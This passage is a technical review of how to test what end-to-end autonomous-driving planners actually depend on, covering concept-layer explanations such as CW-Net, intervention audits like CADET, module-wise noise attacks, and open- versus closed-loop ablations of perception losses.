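A known cost formula limits the effect of information hidden in the decimals of a map's occupancy probabilities. If the collision cost is ten times the occupancy probability, raising the probability from 0.91 to 0.97 adds only 0.6 to the cost of a path. A neural network that takes the same map as input could output a completely different path after that change.

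### Driving models with a concept layer

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, which Echterhoff and colleagues presented at the WACV computer vision conference in 2024, adds a concept layer to a model that predicts steering and the gap to the vehicle ahead. A pretrained vision-language model scores how well each camera frame matches a list of written descriptions of driving scenes. A second network predicts the driving commands from the sequence of scores. Engineers can see which descriptions scored highly when a command changed.

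The scores are continuous measures of similarity between an image and a phrase, and inputs of this kind leaked strongly in LF-CBM. Many frames can have similar scores for "a pedestrian crossing" but differ in the decimals because of the light, the weather or the type of street. The descriptions with the highest scores may therefore be only part of what determines the steering. Rounding the scores, or swapping them between frames that fit the same descriptions, would help show how large that part is.

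*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to video. Its model predicts a human driver's next manoeuvre and gives reasons based on the road scene and the driver's gaze. The model could support a driver-assistance system, but it doesn't plan a path, so its concepts are not evidence about a planner.

### CW-Net on a test car

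Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional have come closest to testing this kind of explanation in real driving. They put the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) on one of Motional's robotaxis and published the work in *Nature* in September 2026. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues released an earlier version as a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

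CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing learned planner and converts the earlier layers' features of the scene into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The final part of the planner uses those concepts to choose what the car does, and a display shows them to the driver. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the concept classifier on 130 million labelled examples. They also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding the concepts would not make the car drive worse.

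The researchers call the explanations "causally faithful" and base this claim on the layout. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Momchil Tomov of Motional, one of the paper's senior researchers, writes that the final decision stage acts only on the concepts (Tomov, 2026). He contrasts this with natural-language explanations, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate. If his description is correct, CW-Net has closed the bypass path that PARA-Drive and UniAD leave open.

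The layout alone does not rule out leakage. Kenny and colleagues train the concepts and the planner jointly, the method that leaked most in the X-ray experiments. If the final stage receives concept scores as continuous numbers, a score of 0.8 for "approaching stopped vehicle" could lead to a different path than 0.7 would, for reasons unrelated to stopped vehicles.

The preprint gives an F1 score of 0.31 for the concepts, where 1 would mean no missed concepts and no false ones. Yet Tomov says that driving performance differed by less than 1% from leading planners. Both results could occur if the model's concept scores carried useful information that their labels didn't. Concepts that are rare or hard to define could also explain the results, because they can lower an F1 score without affecting most driving. Rounding the concept scores would be a quick way to check for hidden information.

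The low F1 score doesn't contradict the claim of faithfulness, since a planner can depend on a wrong concept. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped. CW-Net's display read "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The concept was wrong, but it helped the driver predict when the car would stop.

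In another test, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the learned planner was not accounting for the cyclist. The driver became more careful around the cyclist after seeing this. Later analysis found that a backup system had braked the car, and MIT News reports that the planner's own path would have led to a collision. Ordinary black-box testing could have recorded these runs as successful stops.

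The driver studies measured whether people could predict the car's behaviour. The safety driver predicted it more accurately with the explanations, and an online study with 120 participants, based on driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, produced similar results. This supports using the concepts to help a safety driver or an engineer. The studies did not measure how often the concepts are right or how much of the planner's decision they explain.

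The preprint and MIT News describe road tests on private ground, but Tomov says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. He adds that the planner was an early experimental version with notable gaps. The researchers want to cover more concepts and try other training methods, which could improve the driving and the explanations.

In one of the preprint's road events, when the display read "CLOSE", the car was running a variant in which the concept classifier worked alongside the planner and didn't determine the car's path. The explanation may have been accurate, but it lacked the causal link that the researchers claim for CW-Net. A driver would see the same kind of message in either case, so anyone using logs of these messages as evidence needs to know which version was running.

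## Intervening on a model to see what its plan depends on

A safety driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" every time a car stops knows that the message and the stop occur together. To find out whether the concept causes the stop, a tester has to change it inside the model and see whether the car still stops. Researchers call such a change an intervention. Switching off a perception head is one example, and the same steps work for any other item:

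1. Freeze the model's weights and record its plan for a frame.
2. Change or remove one internal item and leave the rest alone. The item might be a query, a box, a cell of an occupancy map or a sentence in a written rationale.
3. Rerun every part of the model that comes after the change.
4. Measure how far the plan has moved.

The distance between the two plans is the planner's reliance on the item:

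r_i = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖₂

Q is the set of queries, e is the car's own state and f is the planner. Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s and the pedestrian is 14 metres ahead. With her query, the six waypoints lie at 3.6, 6.4, 8.4, 9.6, 10 and 10 metres, so the car stops four metres short of her. Without it, they lie at 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 metres. The reliance is the square root of the sum of the six squared differences, which is 18.8 metres.

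The distance the plan moves when a person's query is removed does not show which way it moved, so a planner that sped up on detecting her could score as high as one that slowed down. The tester therefore also has to check that the plan moved the right way. It helps to repeat the test with an object that should not matter, such as a parked car far behind. If the plan moves as far, the planner may just be reacting badly to a missing query.

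### Correlation and causal confusion

Logged outputs and plans can't replace this test. Suppose a model plans to brake in 950 of 1,000 frames with a pedestrian box in the lane, and in 50 of 1,000 frames without one. A model laid out like PARA-Drive could produce these figures because its box head and planner use the same grid. If the tester deletes the boxes and reruns the planner, it still plans to brake in 950 of the first 1,000 frames.

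Correlations in the training data cause a related problem. Imitation learning trains a planner to copy recorded drivers, so using any cue that predicts what the driver did will lower the training loss, even if the cue had no part in the driver's decision. This mistake is called causal confusion. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 demonstration by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine in which the misleading cue was a brake-indicator light. The light comes on because the driver is braking, so it predicts braking very well in recordings. A planner that relies on the light may never start to brake when it drives by itself, because the light stays off until the planner brakes.

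Relying on the car's own motion is another form of causal confusion. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that small deviations on the road can then grow, because the planner keeps extending its own earlier behaviour.

Guo and colleagues argue that training statistics alone can't always identify a cue the planner shouldn't use. If drivers slowed near mailboxes in every recording, a mailbox would seem as reliable a reason to brake as a pedestrian. An intervention can show that the planner responds to the mailbox, but we need a separate standard to determine that it shouldn't.

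### CADET's audit of SparseDrive

CADET, which Guo and colleagues at the carmaker Geely released in June 2026, takes that standard from the geometry of the scene. It gives each detected object a physical-relevance score:

ρ = c·max(π, τ)·ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, and π measures how much the object's present or predicted position overlaps the car's corridor. Urgency, τ, is close to 1 when a collision is near and 0 for an object not on a collision course. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users. A car in the lane ahead with confidence 0.9, full overlap and a weight of 1 scores 0.9. The researchers count objects as relevant if they score 0.6 or above and irrelevant if they score below 0.2.

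They applied this to a frozen, publicly available SparseDrive model on 81 nuScenes frames, about two drives' worth. For each of 4,016 object queries, they set the object's feature vector to zero, reran only the planning part of the model, and recorded the relative change in the planned path.

Removing a relevant object moved SparseDrive's plan by 0.046 on average, and removing an irrelevant one moved it by 0.005. The ratio of about 9.5 is direct evidence that the plan depends mostly on objects that could affect the car. However, removing the most influential irrelevant object in a frame moved the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as removing an average relevant one.

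That last comparison is between a maximum and a mean, which makes the result look worse than it is. Each frame had about 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 values is usually well above their average. If the influences followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest of 40 would average about 0.021. The measured value is more than twice that, so some irrelevant objects probably do have unusually large influence. The relevant group was also small, with only 64 objects in the 81 frames.

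CADET flags objects that combine high influence with low relevance. Leaving out a term that plays no part in a single-frame audit, the score is

s_i = (r_i / r_max)·(1 − ρ_i)

where r_max is the largest reliance in the same frame. The score becomes zero if ρ is 0.6 or more, and CADET flags anything above 0.5. Dividing by r_max has an awkward consequence. In a frame with only irrelevant objects, the most influential one always scores above 0.8, even if it moves the plan by a millimetre. An auditor should therefore report the distances as well as the flags.

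### A synthetic benchmark and a flawed stability test

Real recordings have no labels showing what a planner mistakenly depends on, so Guo and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark, SpurGen, with 400 scenes and a simple mock planner. They built two faults into the planner, which brakes for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. They compared methods of finding the objects responsible by precision, the share of flagged objects that actually caused a fault, and recall, the share of faults that the method found.

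| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CADET's combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| High influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Low relevance only | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Influence that varies with conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Influence alone also picks out vehicles that the planner should brake for, and low relevance alone picks out roadside trees that the planner already ignores. The combined score works much better, but the planted faults favor it because they involve mailboxes and billboards. The relevance formula marks stationary objects beside the road as irrelevant, and mailboxes and billboards usually fit that description.

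The researchers also tried a repair that removes the flagged objects before the planner runs. They found a flaw in the obvious test of such a repair, which is to delete every object with a low relevance score and check that the plan stays the same. A crude repair that removes all low-relevance objects passes perfectly, because it leaves nothing for the test to delete.

One better test deletes objects that the scene generator placed well clear of the car's corridor, without using the relevance score. Another inserts a new object off to the side and compares the plans with and without it. A stability of 1 means the plan did not change.

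| Repair | Delete by relevance score | Delete by generator's record | Insert an object | Objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0% |
| Remove all low-relevance objects | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 67% |
| Remove CADET's flagged objects | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

The crude repair still gives the most stable plan, but only because it hides two thirds of the objects. A stability score therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of the scene that the repair removed. Test cases also need to come from a different source than the score that guides the repair.

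No one had labelled the irrelevant objects in the nuScenes frames, so only the flawed test was possible on them. Removing the flagged objects raised stability from 0.887 to 0.896, and Guo and colleagues treat even this small gain as an upper limit.

### What the audit leaves untested

CADET removes latent features rather than editing the box decoded from them. Sun and colleagues describe SparseDrive as representing each object with a feature vector and a box, both of which enter the planner. Setting the vector to zero may leave the box's position unchanged, so the measured influence can't be attributed to the readable box.

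A low reliance is also ambiguous. If the plan barely moves when the pedestrian's query is removed, the plan may not depend on her, or SparseDrive's planner may be getting her position from the front-camera features it also receives. If two pedestrians cross side by side, the car still brakes for one when the other's query is removed, so both have a reliance near zero. Guo and colleagues plan to add a test for dependence spread over many queries.

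The relevance score depends on the model's own detections, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses has no query to remove and no score. A pedestrian detected with low confidence can be wrongly flagged. Suppose she is standing in the lane, but the detector's confidence is only 0.4. With a class weight of 1, her relevance is also 0.4. If the planner brakes for her more than for anything else in the frame, her flagging score is 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6. CADET would flag her as a mistaken dependence, and the repair would remove her, because its safeguard for relevant objects applies only when relevance is at least 0.6.

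Some objects outside the car's path are good reasons to slow down. A stationary delivery van at the kerb may have a relevance near zero, but a careful driver slows beside it in case someone steps out. An audit based on collision geometry could count that caution as a fault.

The audit also resets SparseDrive's memory before each frame, so it can't detect whether the plan depends on earlier frames. The test is also open-loop, meaning the car never drives the changed plan. Removing the flagged objects increased the average path error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, but open-loop error is a poor guide to whether the driving became worse. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) notes that a simple network using only the car's own motion can match leading scores on such tests.

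### Edits to individual perception outputs

Researchers have edited readable detections for longer than queries, mostly to test separate planners. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) measured the distance between the paths a planner produced from simulated and from real perception outputs, which is similar to the reliance measure above. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scored detections by their influence on a planner. People judging detection quality agreed with this score more often than with standard ones.

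Such scores apply only to the planner used in the test, as *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out. If retraining changes the planner, the tester has to repeat the interventions, even if the boxes are as accurate as before.

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) shows that perception errors can score well on accuracy and still make a planner break driving rules. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when a planner does use the boxes. The paper's method does not cover end-to-end models.

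Random edits can also be unrealistic. *EMPERROR* (2024) trains a model to reproduce a real detector's mistakes, then uses the reproduced mistakes to test an imitation-trained planner. The method changes explicit outputs such as bounding boxes. The paper suggests extending it to latent features so that testers could apply it to modular end-to-end models.

### Noise between UniAD's modules

In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added noise to UniAD's camera images and to the queries passing between its modules. They adjusted the noise in ten steps to increase the errors of every task. The average path error rose from 1.09 to 5.37 metres and the collision rate from 0.32% to 4.33%. With noise tailored to the images alone, the path error was 2.90 metres and the collision rate 2.27%. They left out the occupancy map because UniAD uses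 it only in the final correction, and their method could not optimise through that step.

The plan is therefore sensitive to the latent connections, but the experiment changed all of them at once and can't show which one mattered. *RobustE2E* (2024) disturbed one connection at a time, with noise designed to damage either a particular task or the plan. Noise aimed at the tasks increased the forecast error by 2.32 metres on average, and noise aimed at the plan increased it by only 0.19 metres. The noise aimed at the plan still damaged the plan more, so a planner can go badly wrong while its forecasts look only slightly worse.

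The effect of noise also depended on where it was added. Noise in the queries passed from the tracker to the motion module damaged the plan more than image noise did, but image noise damaged the forecasts and the occupancy map more. Noise between the motion and occupancy modules had little effect on path error and a slightly clearer effect on collisions. This fits the limited role of occupancy in UniAD's planning.

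The ranking of the connections is less certain. The experiments used the same noise limit for images and latent features, but a change of 0.2 in a pixel value is not equivalent to a change of 0.2 in a query. Optimised noise can also push a query into a state that no street scene would produce. The results therefore show how much damage corrupting a connection can do, which may differ from how much the planner normally relies on that connection.

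### Substituting true perception or another planner

A tester can also replace the whole perception stage. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) exchanged the inputs of VAD and PLUTO, a planner designed to receive the true positions of road users and a detailed map. It then tested both models closed-loop on 220 simulated routes. VAD's driving score rose from 44.31 to 48.76 out of 100 when it received true scene information, and PLUTO's fell from 64.74 to 61.37 when it received features from VAD's cameras.

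Replacing VAD's perception with perfect perception raised its score by fewer than five points, while changes to its internal design and training raised it to 56.38. Most of the shortfall seems to come from how VAD plans. The replacement does not show how much the original planner relies on its perception outputs, because a planner generally has to be trained to use a new kind of input. An intervention on the original model would have to keep the planner's weights fixed.

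Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, kept UniAD's perception frozen and replaced its planner with each of sixteen hand-written ones. These planners received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts, vehicle occupancy and drivable-area mask. UniAD's own planner does not receive the mask. Look tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed real drives and adds other cars.

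Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's, and seven scored lower. The best replacement raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It also completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car.

Look reasonably attributes those 31 crashes to the planner, since another planner avoided them using UniAD's readable outputs. But this result doesn't show that UniAD's own planner used those outputs. The other 151 crashes weren't necessarily perception failures, because the replacement planner also makes mistakes. The two planners also took different paths, so the perception network received different images as each run went on.

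### CausalVAD's retraining

Tang and colleagues tried to prevent causal confusion by changing VAD and retraining it from scratch. They base the design on a formula for separating a cause from the context in which it usually appears:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z)·P(z)

In the formula, Y is the plan, S is the scene information and z is the context. The term do(S) means setting S deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur. Suppose that when the car ahead brakes, recorded drivers slow down 90% of the time at junctions and 50% elsewhere. If 90% of these cases happen at junctions, the recordings show drivers slowing down 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. The formula instead weights each context by its share of all driving. If junctions make up 20% of driving, it gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%. The recorded figure is higher because junctions are more common among the braking cases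 than in driving overall.

No one has a full list of contexts for real driving, so CausalVAD estimates them by grouping the queries of a trained VAD model into typical patterns, such as straight lanes. The new model then learns to subtract the part of each query that those patterns predict. Tang and colleagues call this an approximation and do not claim to prove that it isolates true causes.

One test changed the car's reported speed. With the speed set to zero, the path error of VAD-tiny, a small version of VAD, rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres, while CausalVAD's rose from 0.54 to 4.80. CausalVAD's error rose by fewer metres, but both errors grew about ninefold. Speed is also a legitimate input to planning, since a car standing still can't cover the same distance in three seconds as one already moving. A large error after this change therefore doesn't by itself show that the planner relies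 on a shortcut.

In another test, Tang and colleagues added noise to the queries for other road users. At the highest noise level, VAD-tiny's collision rate rose from 0.44% to 1.87%, and CausalVAD's from 0.11% to 0.38%. They interpret CausalVAD's stability as evidence that it no longer uses misleading links. It could also mean that its planner relies less on information about other road users. PARA-Drive's collision rate would not change in this test, because its planner never receives such queries. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would have to make a meaningful change, such as moving a car into the lane, and check whether CausalVAD's plan changes.

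Whatever that test found, it would apply only to CausalVAD and not to an existing VAD model in a vehicle.

### Matching the intervention to the claim

| Intervention | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one object's features, as Guo and colleagues did | The plan depends on those features in that frame | Whether it depends on the decoded box |
| Edit a box and keep its features | The plan depends on the readable value | Whether other routes can override it |
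| Add noise at one connection, as in *RobustE2E* | Errors at that point can damage the plan | What the planner normally uses there |
| Supply true perception to a frozen planner | How much perception errors limit the driving | Why the plan stays the same, if it does |
| Replace the planner, as Look did | The outputs contain enough information to avoid certain crashes | Whether the original planner uses them |
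| Change the reported speed, as Tang and colleagues did | The plan depends on the car's own motion | Whether that dependence is a fault |
| Retrain with altered queries, as in CausalVAD | Another model can be less sensitive to some changes | What the original model depends on |

For a safety argument that relies on boxes, the most useful test changes the box and the features separately. If the car still stops at 10 metres when only the pedestrian's box is deleted, but continues to 24 metres when only her features are removed, the planner is using the features, and the box could be wrong without affecting the path. If the car stops as long as either remains, the box contributes, but the planner can do without it. If deleting the box alone makes the car continue to 24 metres, the plan depends on the box in that frame. The tester can then move the box sideways in small steps and check that the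 car stops braking only once the box is clear of the car's path.

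## Reading ablations of auxiliary supervision

Unlike an intervention, an ablation of auxiliary supervision changes the model's weights. The developer removes one training loss, such as the loss for detecting objects, trains a second model and compares how well the two drive. If S(λ) is the driving score of a model trained on L_plan + λ·L_aux, the ablation measures

S(λ) − S(0)

A positive difference means that the auxiliary task helped the model learn to drive, but the planner may not use the task's output on the road. For example, the map task reduced PARA-Drive's lane errors, although the model's planner never receives the map.

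A difference of zero is ambiguous too, because the model trained without boxes may learn to find the same objects in the grid.

Removing a task can also remove a component the car uses while driving. Latent TransFuser, a camera-only version of the TransFuser planner, sometimes creeps forward from a standstill, unless its detection head detects an object in a small area just ahead. Deleting the detection task would change both the training and this check, so a change in the driving score could come from either or both.

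### Why open-loop scores mislead

Many ablations use open-loop tests, which measure how far the planned path is from the recorded one. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) points out that this distance can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the recorded driver travels at 8 m/s. One planner stays in the lane but drives at 7 m/s, so its six waypoints, spaced half a second apart, miss the recorded ones by 0.5 to 3 metres, 1.75 on average. Another keeps the driver's speed but drifts 0.3 metres further left at each waypoint. It ends up 1.8 metres closer to oncoming traffic, yet it scores better, with an average error of 1.05 metres.

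The recorded traffic also can't respond to the plan. NVIDIA explains that if the car changes lanes, a vehicle beside it may continue along its recorded path.

The most serious problem is that a planner can score well without any information about the street. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and route command. On nuScenes, Ego-MLP matched UniAD and VAD, even when their planners also received the car's own motion.

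| Planner | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Paths crossing the kerb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD with own motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD with own motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| The same VAD, given blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |

The cars drive straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so continuing the current motion is usually close to what the human driver did. The last row gives results for a trained VAD model run on blank images. Its detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, but its average path error rose by only nine centimetres. Collisions rose by about two thirds, though from a very low rate.

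A planner that mostly extrapolates its own past motion gains little from better perception, so removing the detection loss would barely change its score. A developer might then conclude that detection is useless for driving, when the test hardly required it.

The mix of scenes in a test set can even reverse a result. When Li and colleagues added a map task to a simple planner that had no perception labels, its collision rate rose from 0.40% to 0.91% in straight driving but fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns. The average rose from 0.59% to 0.89% because turns make up only about 13% of the test set. If they made up more than about a quarter, the average would fall.

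Whether a component appears to help also depends on the score. The map task reduced the share of paths crossing the kerb from 4.26% to 2.60%. In the same study, UniAD's occupancy correction lowered collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

Weng and colleagues found a similar reversal when they re-evaluated planners for the PARA-Drive study. The own-motion planner they tested, AD-MLP, also receives the car's past path. It collided less often than UniAD over the whole validation set (0.20% against 0.40%) but more often on the 686 frames with turns or lane changes (0.94% against 0.15%). At three seconds, the rates on those frames were 3.62% for AD-MLP and 0.73% for UniAD, or about 25 colliding paths against five.

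Weng and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests remain informative if they include such scenes and check whether paths stay on the road and in the lane. The tests also need consistent scoring. UniAD's original scoring method gave even the human drivers' recorded paths a collision rate of 0.38%, because it used a coarse grid and did not rotate the car's outline as the car turned. VAD's published collision rate at three seconds was 0.40%, but only because it averaged in the earlier, safer moments. Without the averaging, it was 1.11%. These differences are larger than the effects many ablations report.

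### What closed-loop scores add

In a closed-loop test, a planner that drifts left has to continue from where it ends up, and one that brakes too late hits the car ahead. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists open-loop and closed-loop scores together for Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

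| Planner | Open-loop path error (m) | Driving score | Successful routes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 3.64 | 18.05 | 0 |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 | 59.90 | 30.00 |
| UniAD-Base | 0.73 | 45.81 | 16.36 |
| VeteranAD | 0.60 | 64.22 | 33.85 |

AD-MLP failed every route. UniAD's path error was less than half of TCP-traj's, yet TCP-traj succeeded on almost twice as many routes. TCP-traj had the advantage of learning from an expert driver's internal features, so we can't attribute the gap to any one design choice. The results still show that a model with lower path error can drive much worse.

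AD-MLP also had by far the largest path error here, although it did well on nuScenes. Some open-loop tests therefore expose a planner without perception when the recorded drives require it to react.

### Ablations of TransFuser in CARLA

Some of the most carefully repeated closed-loop experiments come from work on TransFuser and its successors. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger trained models on six CARLA towns and tested them on 16 routes in two others. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested each trained model three times. The perception tasks were depth, segmentation of the camera image, a bird's-eye-view map and vehicle boxes.

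| Training | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|
| All losses together | 50 ± 3 | 0.83 |
| Perception losses first, then all losses | 54 ± 1 | 0.79 |
| Perception losses first, then a frozen encoder | 44 ± 6 | 1.21 |
| Perception losses first, then all losses, with three times the data | 60 ± 6 | 0.73 |

The number after ± is the standard deviation between training seeds. All four versions used perception losses, so the experiment measures when those losses help, not whether the model needs them. Perception pretraining doubled the training time, but this does not explain the gain, because Jaeger and colleagues found no benefit from doubling the length of single-stage training.

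Freezing the encoder is interesting for a safety argument because planning losses then can't degrade perception outputs that engineers have already tested. UniAD freezes its encoder during joint training. In the CARLA experiment, however, freezing it lowered the score by ten points and raised vehicle collisions by about half. Features good enough to decode boxes and maps evidently lacked something the planner needed.

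All of these differences are less certain than they look. With three seeds on each side, the standard error of the gain from 50 to 54 is

√(3²/3 + 1²/3) ≈ 1.8

so the gain is about 2.2 standard errors. The drop caused by freezing is about 2.8. With so few runs, a difference generally needs to reach three or four standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. The results are good reasons to try perception pretraining, but they don't establish the size of its effect.

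### An accurate map that the planner ignored

Jaeger and colleagues also describe a case in which auxiliary supervision succeeded but the planner did not use what the encoder had learned. On a night-time route, TransFuser's map head drew the road accurately, but the planned path cut into the opposing lane towards the next target point. Target points mark the car's route and lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average.

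They suspected that the problem lay between the encoder and the planner, where TransFuser averaged the features over the whole grid and so discarded most of the information about where things are. They replaced the averaging with attention, which let the planner take information from particular places in the grid. The driving score rose from 39 ± 9 to 43 ± 6, and collisions with static objects such as poles fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre.

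The value of a perception loss therefore depends on whether the planner can access the features that the loss improves. Ablating the map task might have shown that it helped little in the averaging version and more in the attention version. In both versions, the map itself is still a side output.

The successors still train perception but withhold inputs the planner could copy until later in training. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes version 0.2 of py123d_garage, the driving software that the research group KE:SAI released in November 2026. The encoder first learns segmentation and boxes without receiving the car's speed or any target points. The next stage adds a planner with access to the speed, and target points come last. KE:SAI reasons that a network given the speed from the start can learn to maintain it and then brake too late for a slowing car.

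KE:SAI found that first training the planner without target points worked better than supplying them throughout, with the same compute. In the last stage, it drops each of the three target points with 91% probability, so about 75% of the examples contain none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). This comparison varies the target points but not the perception losses, so it is stronger evidence for the order of training than for any particular perception task.

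### Bench2Drive ablations

Two closed-loop results on Bench2Drive seem to conflict on whether auxiliary tasks help. Removing the risk task from DRiF cut its share of successful routes by 31 percentage points, while Holtz and colleagues saw no benefit from any task except object detection.

The results may be compatible, because the DRiF ablation removed the model's only task about moving road users, while Holtz and colleagues kept one. A planner may benefit greatly from one such task and much less from a second or third.

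### TransFuser with and without perception losses

Zhang and colleagues at OpenDriveLab published the most direct comparison in October 2026. TransFuser's extended NAVSIM score was 83.6 with its detection and map losses and 82.6 without them.

NAVSIM is not fully closed-loop, because the planner never replans and, in this test, the other traffic doesn't react. A planner that would have recovered from a small error therefore gets the same score as one that would have made it worse. NAVSIM is still a better guide than path error. Andreas Geiger reported in a September 2026 talk, listed on KE:SAI's *Talks* page, that NAVSIM scores follow closed-loop performance far more closely than open-loop measures do.

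The separate scores show where the point came from.

| Score | With perception losses | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 97.1 | 97.0 |
| Stays on drivable area | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| Drives in the right direction | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Keeps a time margin | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| Keeps to the lane | 95.9 | 94.3 |

Lane keeping improved most. Collision avoidance hardly changed, although one of the losses trained the model to detect other road users. The researchers report one score for each version and don't show how much scores varied between training runs, so even the one-point gain in the total score could be partly due to chance.

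Similar total scores can also hide an important difference. With an encoder trained to match DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, TransFuser scored 88.8 with perception losses and 89.1 without them. But it left the drivable area in 9.1% of scenarios without those losses, compared with 5.6% with them. The total may understate this gap because it can leave out violations that the human driver also committed.

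The quality of the readable map is also a separate matter. On a scale from 0 to 100, the map's overlap with the true positions was 62.3 for roads and 27.1 for vehicles, but below 0.5 for pedestrians. A developer could truthfully report that perception supervision improved this planner, even though its map would be useless as evidence about the pedestrian in front of the van.

### Why the results conflict

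Pretrained features explain much of the disagreement about whether planners need perception labels. In *Drive-JEPA*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached the same simple planner to several pretrained encoders and trained it without perception labels. On the first version of NAVSIM, the planner scored 76.1 with DINOv2, 83.4 with SigLIP and 86.1 with V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. Further pretraining on driving videos raised the V-JEPA 2 score to 89.0.

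This range of almost 13 points is far larger than the one point that Zhang and colleagues measured for perception losses. A paper that removes the labels and also switches to a better encoder can report an improvement even if the labels were useful. A perception loss will look more valuable when the encoder starts with poor features, because it teaches what a better encoder would already represent.

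The amount of data is another possible cause. Jaeger and colleagues gained more from tripling it than from perception pretraining, although results varied widely between seeds. More drives contain more examples of braking for pedestrians, so with more data the plan loss alone may teach some of what detection labels teach on a small dataset. A developer would have to run the ablation at several data sizes to find out. If the benefit of the labels shrank as the data grew, a result from 185,000 frames might not apply to a company with millions.

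Two ablations of the same perception loss may also give different results if their recordings use different expert drivers. The experts in CARLA can react to hazards that the car's sensors can't detect, so a model that imitates them receives examples of braking for no visible reason. According to Geiger's talk, TransFuser v6 reached leading results without changes to its architecture, after its developers limited the expert to what the model could see and supplied more target points.

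Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when the model and benchmark names match. Wang and colleagues list TransFuser at 76.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, while Zhang and colleagues list it at 83.6. Most of the component scores are similar, but the progress score is 87.1 in one paper and 97.9 in the other, which suggests different scoring settings. A developer who compared a score from one paper with a score from the other could mistake this seven-point difference for an effect of training.

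Rankings also change between tests. Rap*, a planner trained without perception labels, scored 10.8 points below TransFuser on the standard NAVSIM test, 5.2 points above it on a harder version, and 14.8 points below it in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM. The two planners differ in too many ways for this to be evidence about perception losses, but the result of an ablation on only one of these tests could just as easily reverse on another.

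### Controls for a convincing ablation

Comparing a full model with one that lacks a loss leaves several explanations open. A developer can separate them with a few more runs.

| Additional run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss, but the same starting weights and training time | Better initial features or longer training caused the gain |
| Auxiliary loss with labels shuffled between frames | Any extra loss would have helped |
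| Auxiliary loss in pretraining only | The model needs the task only at the start |
| Full model with its perception heads switched off after training | The outputs affect the driving directly |

Li and colleagues used the first control for their map task. They trained a planner without the task, starting from the same map-trained weights. Its collision rate was 0.42%, so those weights had not caused the higher rate in the version with the task. Zhang and colleagues used a control similar to the second. Training TransFuser to match the features of an untrained vision model lowered its score from 83.6 to 82.0, while matching those of a similar, trained model raised it to 89.0, so the content of the features mattered, not just the presence of another loss.

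The number of training runs should follow from the effect the developer hopes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d when runs vary with standard deviation s, each version needs roughly

n = 15.7·s²/d²

runs. To detect four points on the CARLA driving score, that is about nine runs per version if s is 3 and about 35 if s is 6. Testing one trained model many times doesn't replace these runs, because it measures only the variation in the simulator.

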